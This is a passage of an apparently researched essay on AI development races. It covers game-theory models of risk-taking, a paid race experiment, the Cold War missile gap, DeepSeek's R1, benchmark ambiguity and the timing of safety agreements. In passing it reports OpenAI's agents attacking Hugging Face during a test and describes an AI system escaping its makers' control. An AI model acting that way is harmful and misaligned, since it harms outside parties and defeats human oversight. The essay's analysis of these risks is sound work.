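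Sport provides some evidence that it does. Professional weightlifters announce how much they will try to lift, so researchers can measure the risk they choose separately from how well they do. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found in 2012 that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those far down the rankings took less. The comparison with an AI race is limited, because a failed lift mostly harms the lifter's own chances and weightlifters don't compete out of distrust for whoever might win.

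In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leader may respond to a reckless laggard by rushing too. A disaster would harm both states, so the leader has a reason to win before the laggard gets another chance to cause one. The leader can therefore become less careful without becoming greedier, because it trusts its own work more than its rival's.

Making the technology safer doesn't always help. When enmity is 0.3 and one state is behind, both states use the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither tries anything until one of them has learned more. A discovery that reduced the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using the technology. Once they had started, further safety improvements would help.

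Stafford and colleagues' model and Armstrong and colleagues' model give opposite answers about some close races because they make different assumptions about catching up. In both, a laggard that catches up puts more pressure on the leader, but in Stafford and colleagues' model it has also learned how to use the technology more safely. A company that catches up through years of its own research probably learns something about safety, but one that copies a rival's AI model may get most of the capability and little of the understanding. *The IAEA Solution* examines a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

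The disagreement matters if AI speeds up AI research, so that the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability. Armstrong and colleagues would expect the leader to be careful because it has more room. Stafford and colleagues would expect the risk to depend on whether the laggard is still capable enough to gamble and how much it fears the leader winning.

### How near the finish seems

Competitors may also take more risks because they think the race will end soon, whoever is ahead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes W rounds of careful work. In each round, companies share earnings of b from their products, and the first to finish the race gets a large prize, B. A safe company pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids the cost and moves at a faster speed, s, but a company that is unsafe throughout has a probability p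 of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The model assumes that companies tend to copy whoever is doing better, and uses this to describe which behaviour would spread through an industry.

In the main example, the prize (B) is 10,000 and product earnings per round (b) are 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the companies hardly care about product earnings. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 per round and product earnings are nearly all that matters.

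In a short race we can ignore product earnings and the cost of safety, and measure everything in units of B/W. Two safe companies get ½ each. Two unsafe companies finish s times as fast, and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p, so each expects s(1 − p)/2. They would both be better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe company that faces a safe one takes the whole prize, so it expects s(1 − p) and the safe company gets nothing. Safety spreads only if it pays against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe company averages ¼ against that mix, and an unsafe one averages 3s(1 − p)/4. So safety spreads if

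p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range below 33 percent the innovation zone, because companies do better there by being unsafe and a safety rule would cost them money. Between 33 and 78 percent, every company would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Above 78 percent, the danger to each company is enough to keep it careful without regulation.

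That conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. The calculation includes only the companies' own payoffs, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can seem worth accepting for the sake of speed. If it also counted harm to the public, rules would be worthwhile over a much wider range.

In a short race, it doesn't help to start out safe and then copy the rival's last move. A company that does this falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and then moves at the same speed, so it never catches up, and it loses the whole prize. In a long race, the lost prize matters little, and copying removes most of the unsafe company's advantage from being faster.

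But long races don't always favour caution. If safety costs 1 and nobody detects unsafe work, two safe companies earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each. Being safe is better for both only if p is above 50 percent, compared with 33 percent in the short race. Companies that expect to sell products for a very long time may reasonably find some precautions too expensive.

*To regulate or not* suggests one way motives could change during an AI race without anyone's values changing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which uses the same model, describes a long race as one in which competitors want to do well in every round because they can't expect to reach supremacy soon. If they become convinced that recursive self-improvement is two years away, the final prize becomes worth much more to them per round. But their product earnings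 may also be rising, as Anthropic's are, which gives them more to lose from a setback. Their behaviour therefore depends on whether the expected prize is growing faster than their existing business.

### When one careless competitor endangers everyone

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, several companies release powerful models at about the same time. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets every player use its own version of a risky technology. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its version, and looser restrictions make it more useful for winning. If any player exceeds a danger level that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

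A player that is more careful than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match the most reckless player's. In every stable outcome where players don't choose at random, they all have the same restrictions, even if some of them fear the catastrophe much more than others. Only the player that most wants to win determines how strict those restrictions can be.

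In an example from Polborn, that player values the prize at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The amount of risk depends heavily on how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. If a player with technology 10 percent stronger is about 1.3 times as likely to win as its only rival, two rivals accept at least a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. If the same advantage makes a player about 17 times as likely to win, they accept at least a 42 percent chance, even though the prize is no more valuable.

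These are the safest stable outcomes. The outcome in which no player restrains itself is also always stable, because once one player has abandoned its restrictions, the others gain no safety by keeping theirs.

Adding competitors makes this race safer. With five players, the two risks fall to about 4 and 32 percent, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one. But Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually make the race more dangerous, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms increases the danger. Polborn worked on both the 2025 and 2026 models, which reach opposite results. Restrictions cost no money in the 2025 model, while firms in the 2026 model must divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed total among more firms shifts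 more of it to speed.

The AI industry has features of both models. Waiting a week before a release takes little except time, but a large safety team uses researchers and computing power that could go to the next model. So breaking up a large AI company, or merging two small ones, may not make the race less dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Such a race is much worse than a merely wasteful one, since every firm could be right about this and still hurry towards AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes the technology safer depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

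### What players did for money

The models above describe what competitors would do if they followed certain rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what 338 people did when they played a similar race for small amounts of money. Han had also worked on the model of short and long races.

The researchers recruited players online and paired them. Each player represented a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player who had gone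 further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner of a race could still suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback. A player who lost the race faced no setback, and one player's setback never affected the other.

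The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict their choices in the race.

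The earlier model also failed here. When unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast, it predicts that unsafe behaviour will spread at a risk of 60 percent and that safety will take over at a limit well below 90 percent. The players didn't behave as if they had crossed any such limit.

A possible reason is that, under the rules of the game, it is very profitable in both groups to choose Unsafe one more time than the other player. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and ends up with 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize but risks a setback. In the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the chance of a setback is under 7 percent, and the player expects about 103 units. In the group with a maximum of 90 percent, the chance is 10 percent, and the player expects about 99 units.

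The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that players weren't behaving as the model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two groups was statistically significant in direct comparisons, but not in regressions that controlled for players' backgrounds and previous moves. The groups also played at different times, and players from South Africa made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Players seem to respond to very large differences in risk, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison planned in advance would provide.

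Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on what else the regression included. This result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall. Because the researchers had matched the players randomly, similar behaviour within a pair still suggests that they influenced each other, but it is less certain that they were reacting to the latest move in particular.

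The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. In the simplest regression that included position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, though this could easily be chance. Other regressions let the effect of position depend on both players' last moves. If both had just chosen Safe, being ahead made Unsafe less likely. This effect was barely significant when the regression included the player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113).

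Adding up the coefficients from the version with the significant result gives the effect of being one step further ahead in each situation.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Odds of choosing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.74 times as high |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.92 times as high |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.19 times as high |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.23 times as high |

Only players who had just chosen Safe became more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being behind made them less likely to choose it again. Players chose Unsafe about 58 percent of the time overall, so the pattern in the paper's title probably applied to fewer than half of their decisions. The researchers also had not planned to test for this pattern before they saw the data. This evidence is far too weak to show that falling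 behind drives unsafe development.

The experiment also can't separate fear of falling behind from a calculation of the payoffs. A player who is half a step behind at the end gets none of the prize, and only winners and tied players face a setback. Someone who expects to lose therefore takes no extra risk by choosing Unsafe and might catch up, which is a reason to choose it even without fear.

To explain the results, the researchers built a new model with four types of player. One type always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy their rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The model reproduces the rough pattern across the three groups. This isn't strong evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the four types after seeing the results, and because the model fits best when it assumes that many of the players' choices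 don't follow the payoffs closely.

### Risks to oneself and risks to everyone

The models and the experiment match most closely on imitation. In Polborn's model, careful players loosen their restrictions to match a reckless one, and in the experiment, paid players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rivals did. This suggests that a company's caution depends more on its competitors' behavior than on its managers' temperament. The experiment also gives some support to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that laggards are reckless, but only for players who had been safe until then. It doesn't test patent-race theory's prediction that laggards give up, because staying in the race cost the players nothing.

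Each player's risks fell only on that player. If an AI company caused a large disaster, many of the victims would have had no part in its decision to take the risk. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the first victim was another company. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that the risks of an AI race fall more on individual developers and users than on everyone. That may be true of a faulty product that customers stop buying, but it isn't true of an AI system that escapes its makers' control, which is the disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

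In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains why the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone might restrain competitors less than the risk of one that harms only the company responsible. Suppose a company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone, and a rival will release an equally dangerous system next month whatever the company does. If the company waits, it faces the same 10 percent chance from its rival's system, so waiting only gives up the benefit of going first. If a failure would harm only whoever released the system, waiting would protect the company completely.

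This argument is weaker if the company's restraint might persuade the rival to wait, or if two releases are more dangerous than one. It also doesn't work if the extra month would make the first release safer. But a company that feels sure its rival won't stop could accept the argument even though it fears the catastrophe, and outsiders could then think it didn't care.

Theorists disagree about how much it matters whether a risk is private, falling only on the competitor who takes it, or shared with the others. Han and colleagues report that their main results stay the same when a setback harms other competitors too. Stafford and colleagues find that most of their results also hold for private risks, except that the leader no longer has a reason to rush to prevent the laggard from causing a disaster. In Polborn's model, careful players give up on caution because the danger is shared.

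If shared risks restrain competitors less, the experiment probably makes people look more careful than AI companies would be in the same position. But companies might also be more careful than the players, who were anonymous, couldn't talk to each other and were competing for £2. A company's managers have reputations and regulators to consider, and their families would be caught in the same catastrophe. A shared danger, unlike a private one, also gives rivals a common interest in an agreement. A better test would have one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han list the absence of collective risk among their study's limitations.

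## How do signs of a rival's progress change a race?

The players in the paid experiment could see what their rival had just done, but AI companies and governments have to guess at a rival's progress from test scores, product launches, chip orders and boasts. Some of these signals are wrong, and even a correct one can lead a competitor either to race harder or to ease off.

Learning how far a rival has got can end a needless fear. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into the atomic bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A competitor may also learn that the race is closer than it thought. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how President Eisenhower underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and let the American one run late.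 He sped it up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American attempt failed that December, but the United States had a satellite in orbit by the end of January.

### When knowing more is more dangerous

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams give up safety for speed, and the team with the best score always wins. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all.

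The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. The capability range, μ, is the difference between the highest and lowest capability a team could have. At μ = 1, that difference helps a team as much as dropping every precaution would, and at μ = 2 it helps twice as much.

| Range (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
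|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when neither team knows how strong either team is. Suppose both choose safety level s, so each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(2e), which is one half in the top row. Neither team can do better by cutting safety only when it is weak, because it doesn't know when it is weak.

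A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. When every team's capability is known to all, safety depends on the size of the lead, so the risk comes from close contests.

This explains why full knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the bottom two rows. A weak team usually wins only against another weak team. Doubling the capability range halves the chance that a team falls below a given level, so it quarters the chance that both do. But it only roughly halves the chance that the two teams are close in capability. When the range is wide, close contests are therefore much more common than contests between two weak teams.

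In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the first case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true of companies that have since trained many generations of models. They can't unlearn what they know, but they can still choose how much to tell each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing more when enmity is low and the capability range is narrow, and otherwise keeping secrets, though they admit that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

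### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues use nearly the same model but let a weaker competitor win by luck. If one state's performance is d better than its rival's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)). The race's decisiveness, m, is how reliably a small advantage brings victory. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 55 percent of the time when m is 2, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20. As m grows without limit, the better state always wins, as in the older model.

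In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is higher. If luck matters a lot, two states that discover they are close gain little from cutting corners, so the discovery does less harm. A state that discovers it is far behind also has less reason to gamble, whereas one that knew only its own weakness might gamble in the hope that its rival was weak too. The two papers disagree about sharing information mainly because luck plays no part in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Both find that states would be safest if they didn't know even their own capability.

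Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results in open journals. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have enough material, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4 percent of national income. Greater certainty probably encouraged the spending, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have increased both spending and secrecy whatever the physicists knew.

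Neither model covers lying, because each assumes that competitors know certain things and no competitor chooses what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that rivals agree about how decisive the race is, and suggest dropping this assumption in later work. A state that thinks luck will decide the race may still cut corners if it believes its rival disagrees.

They warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can create risk by making a race look more decisive than it is. Their example was media excitement about large language models at a time when experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Language models have since improved very quickly, which makes the example less convincing. Dismissing real signs of progress as hype is also a mistake, and it isn't obvious in advance which signs are real.

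### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Sputnik followed two months later, and in December American intelligence judged that the Soviet missile programme might be a crash effort. Khrushchev encouraged this belief, claiming that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In February 1959 he said mass production was under way. That June an internal CIA paper accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

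Some evidence pointed the other way. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959, but they had carried out only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was deliberate, not a crash effort. The official estimate of February 1960 reflected this view but still forecast a large force. The next table compares its forecasts of Soviet missiles ready on launchers with the numbers analysts later established.

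| Date | Actual number | Air Force's estimate | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The analysts had seen real tests but wrongly assumed that a country that kept testing a missile would build it in large numbers. The first Soviet missile, the SS-6, was huge, needed fuel that it couldn't store for long, and was much better suited to launching satellites. The Soviet Union had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

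Analysts also disagreed about why they couldn't find the missiles. A CIA analyst worked out that a force of about 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who ought to have left some trace. The Air Force replied that the evidence must be in the large parts of the Soviet Union that American spy planes had not photographed. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected sites, and the flights stopped.

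Estimates of Soviet missile numbers tended to match the interests of the people who made them. In 1960, the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 50 missiles by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo. The Air Force would get most of the American missiles built in reply. McNamara, who opposed the Air Force's estimate as defence secretary, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it misread the data in good faith.

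From August 1960, American satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax. By 21 September, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The estimate appears in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), later published by the State Department. It was still too high, and the Air Force's own figure was higher, at about 50 launchers that summer.

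### What the correction changed

The United States already had 42 long-range missiles on land and 80 in submarines, so it was well ahead. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only reason for building more, it could have stopped. The National Security Archive's copy of *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961) is dated two days after the new estimate. In it, McNamara proposed having 1,887 missiles by 1967, including 1,000 Minuteman missiles, none of which were in service yet.

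The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* assumes that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers, still far fewer than the earlier estimates. McNamara argued for building more American weapons because enough had to survive a surprise attack to destroy Soviet bases and, if necessary, cities. Satellites had corrected the count of existing Soviet missiles, but he wrote that nobody could know how many the Soviets would have in the mid-1960s, partly because they might not have decided yet.

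The correction may still have prevented a much bigger build-up. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen by 1967, and McNamara argued that the services' extra weapons would cost about $10 billion and destroy few additional targets. That argument would have been harder to win if people still believed in hundreds of Soviet missiles. In December 1963, the budget director, Kermit Gordon, told President Johnson that the need for more than the 950 Minutemen already approved was "questionable" (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). The military had begun by fearing a gap, but it was defending a lead by the time the Pentagon considered cutting an approved force of 1,200 to 1,000. Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that the cut would reduce American superiority (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*).

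Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to show how private information makes a race riskier. They suggest that if the Soviet Union had proved its claims, the United States might have seen that it was far behind and held back. This seems doubtful, because most of the American build-up came after the United States learned that the Soviet claims were false. It had about 40 land-based missiles at that point and more than 1,000 by 1965. It was also a rich country that had responded to Sputnik by speeding up, so proof that the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles probably would not have made it give up.

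Kennedy also made the true balance public. According to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, he feared that other countries believed his own campaign speeches about American weakness, so he sent a Pentagon official to describe American strength and edited the speech line by line. Khrushchev learned from the speech that the Americans knew he was behind. By the September estimate, he had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. A year after the speech, he put medium-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians explain partly as a cheap way to make up for the long-range ones he lacked. Exposing Soviet weakness reassured the Americans but may have led Khrushchev to take a bigger risk.

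### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in long written steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, four months after o1 had appeared in preview. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published how it had trained the model, so outsiders could check most of its claims about the model's abilities.

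The cost was much harder to check. Newspapers repeated a figure of about $5.6 million from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on. The figure was DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final training run, and DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments. Many readers took it for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI. On 27 January Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value because investors thought AI companies might need far fewer chips.

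Later estimates differed widely because they measured different things. The consultancy SemiAnalysis thought that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. In a Nature paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. These figures could all be right, since a single training run costs much less than all the chips a company has bought. In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, Amodei said that one of Anthropic's models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older. By his account, DeepSeek's progress was roughly what one would expect from falling costs. He was also arguing for export controls in the essay, and that argument would have been weaker if readers believed a Chinese company hardly needed chips.

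People drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's R1. Investors briefly concluded that a lead in chips was worth less than they had thought. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, which suggests a closer race and a reason to hurry. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, but they worried more about data and security than about who was ahead.

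It is hard to show that R1 made American companies go faster. Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and the company released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. But he had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. The largest American technology companies confirmed or raised their spending plans within weeks of R1's release, but they had already been raising them. R1 seems to have given people a new argument for what they were already doing.

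### One model, two scores

Test results depend on how the test is set up, though they should be easier to interpret than costs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles in which an AI system has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

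Both scores are accurate, though Astra failed more than a third of the test by the first and almost none of it by the second. The first is better for judging who is ahead, because the foundation can run other companies' models in the same way. The second is better for judging what people can do with Astra, since a customer or a hacker can use whatever software works best. Comparing one company's 99.9 with a rival's score on the standard software could exaggerate the lead, because the rival's model might also improve with software designed for it.

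When every model does well on a test, rivals may think they are nearly level even though one is far ahead. If two models score 97 and 99 percent, the second may be slightly better or far better, and the test can't show which. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a false belief that the race is close would make both rivals less careful.

### Boasting and hiding

A company that wants money or recruits benefits from seeming further ahead than it is, but it may also want rivals to relax and regulators to believe that its newest system is less dangerous than it is. A public claim reaches all these audiences at once. When Anthropic publishes its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, it gives OpenAI a reason to hurry as well as giving investors a reason to buy. A company can avoid some of this problem by showing investors its progress privately, so the most flattering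 evidence may be the hardest for outsiders to see.

Competitors can also gain by exaggerating a rival's progress. The Air Force's high estimates supported its requests for missiles, and an AI company that wants lighter regulation can point to China's progress. A competitor sometimes does better to hide its own progress than to boast about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that South Africa built its bombs secretly and did not set off a race with its neighbours. Khrushchev boasted to win concessions, but the United States responded with a large missile programme.

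Even honest competitors can misread each other. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and that scientists, military planners and politicians within one government may judge the same uncertainty differently. The CIA and the Air Force reached different judgments for years from mostly the same evidence.

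Unreleased models make a lead harder to judge. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos, anyone who compared only products on general sale would have underestimated the company. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches one an American company released seven months earlier. If the American company had finished its model four months before releasing it, and the Chinese company released its own immediately, the American company finished eleven months ahead. If both companies waited four months, it finished seven months ahead.

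Disclosure rules don't necessarily reveal a rival's progress. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. A rule that covered only those models would leave outsiders guessing about the systems companies use for their own research, and those systems may matter most for the size of a lead.

### How long are the leads?

The gap between the leading American companies is small enough to change within weeks. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. By the end of the month, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The five-point difference may reflect release dates more than whose research is further along.

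The Chinese company Xiaomi said that month that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the index. That is about 7 points behind Astra and 12 behind Opus 5.5, so a single American release nearly doubled the apparent gap. How many months the gap represents also depends on how fast the best score rises. Twelve points is a year at one point a month, but four months at three points a month.

Estimates in months differ too. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Its more recent figure of about four months measures how far open models from any country trail closed ones, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Mowshowitz is more confident in the American lead than McGuire, but they may not disagree much about the evidence. A seven-month lead could be long enough for the leading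 country to give up some of it for safety and still short enough to encourage the country behind.

### Do signals matter more later?

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model implies that learning a rival is close gives both sides a stronger reason to cut corners near the end of a race, when a small advantage may settle it, than it would earlier. If companies come to believe that the first to automate its own research will gain a permanent lead, a rumour about a rival's progress could affect how much testing they do.

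Signs of a rival's progress probably matter less for whether competitors stay in the race. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead, and American companies didn't cancel their data centres after DeepSeek released R1. By the time a mistake is discovered, the people who acted on it often have contracts and new reasons to continue.

A rival's progress in AI is also getting harder to judge, as tests reach their limits and companies use more of their best systems internally. The missile gap became easier to judge over time because analysts could count launch sites in satellite photographs. Photographs of a data centre don't show what the chips inside are training or how well the result works. American intelligence took four years after Sputnik to correct its overestimate of Soviet missiles, but a company that hears a false report that its rival's AI has begun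 to improve itself may decide within days whether to skip a safety test.

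## Is it easier to agree on safety early or late in a race?

A company that has only days to decide whether to skip a safety test has no time to negotiate with its rivals. An agreement can restrain it only if one already exists, which is one reason to agree early. But people who agree early may limit the wrong thing, because they don't yet know what will be dangerous.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety: the companies trust each other, they gain a lot if everybody is careful, they lose a lot if nobody is, a company that is careful alone loses little, and a company that cheats while the others are careful gains little. Early in a race, a few months' delay matters less, so companies have less to fear from being careful alone and less to gain from cheating. Later, they have better evidence of what they would all lose if nobody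 were careful, but all five conditions may never hold at once.

### Before anyone knows who will lead

Suppose a rule would make the leading company wait three months before releasing each new model. The leader would lose 10 units, and the laggard would gain 14 because it would face less pressure. If two companies each have an even chance of leading, both expect to gain 2 and should accept the rule. Once one of them knows it is ahead, it expects to lose 10 and will refuse unless the laggard can compensate it.

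Early agreements also have fewer opponents. Anthropic could have accepted a limit on computing power much more easily before it signed its contracts for chips and servers.

In 1980, the British academic David Collingridge described the trouble with acting early. People can easily control a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, diplomats who tried to limit dangerous AI in 2016, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, might have written rules for systems that teach themselves by playing games, which would not have covered language models.

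Inspectors also can't check a limit until somebody knows what to count. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that governments have no incentive to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to enforce. They may still sign something vague for political reasons. Early agreements may therefore be easy to reach partly because they require little.

### Once the danger is visible

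Late in a race, accidents may have made the dangers clear to everyone, and engineers know more about which machines and materials an inspector should count. Rivals may also be closer in strength, which makes it easier for them to accept the same limit. A rival that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze that keeps it there.

Danger may not make governments more willing to negotiate, though. During the Cold War, technical failures or human errors sometimes made people fear an imminent nuclear attack. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that these false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. But the public didn't hear about some of them until years later, so they are a poor test of what happens when everybody can see the danger.

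Waiting makes agreement harder, mainly because the prize gets closer but also because civilian use grows. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of governments that want to limit a costly military competition over a technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. The more hospitals and banks rely on AI, the more a limit on it will hurt people who have nothing to do with the race.

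### What nearness and danger do to the temptation to cheat

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how these effects work against each other. In each round, two competitors choose whether to race or hold back. A competitor gets T if it races while the other holds back, R if both hold back and P if both race. The chance of another round is d. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and from then on always races.

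If both always hold back, each expects R/(1 − d) in total. A competitor that races gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numbers in this table are made up. In the last row, racing carries a 50 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out the payoffs from racing, which halves T and P.

| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest d at which restraint holds | Rounds they must expect |
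|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize far away | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Prize close | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Prize close, racing dangerous | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.6 |

Cheating becomes more tempting as the prize gets closer, but danger reduces the temptation. With these numbers, a 40 percent chance of disaster would exactly offset the larger prize. If the chance were above two thirds, neither competitor would want to race alone, even with no later round in which to punish it.

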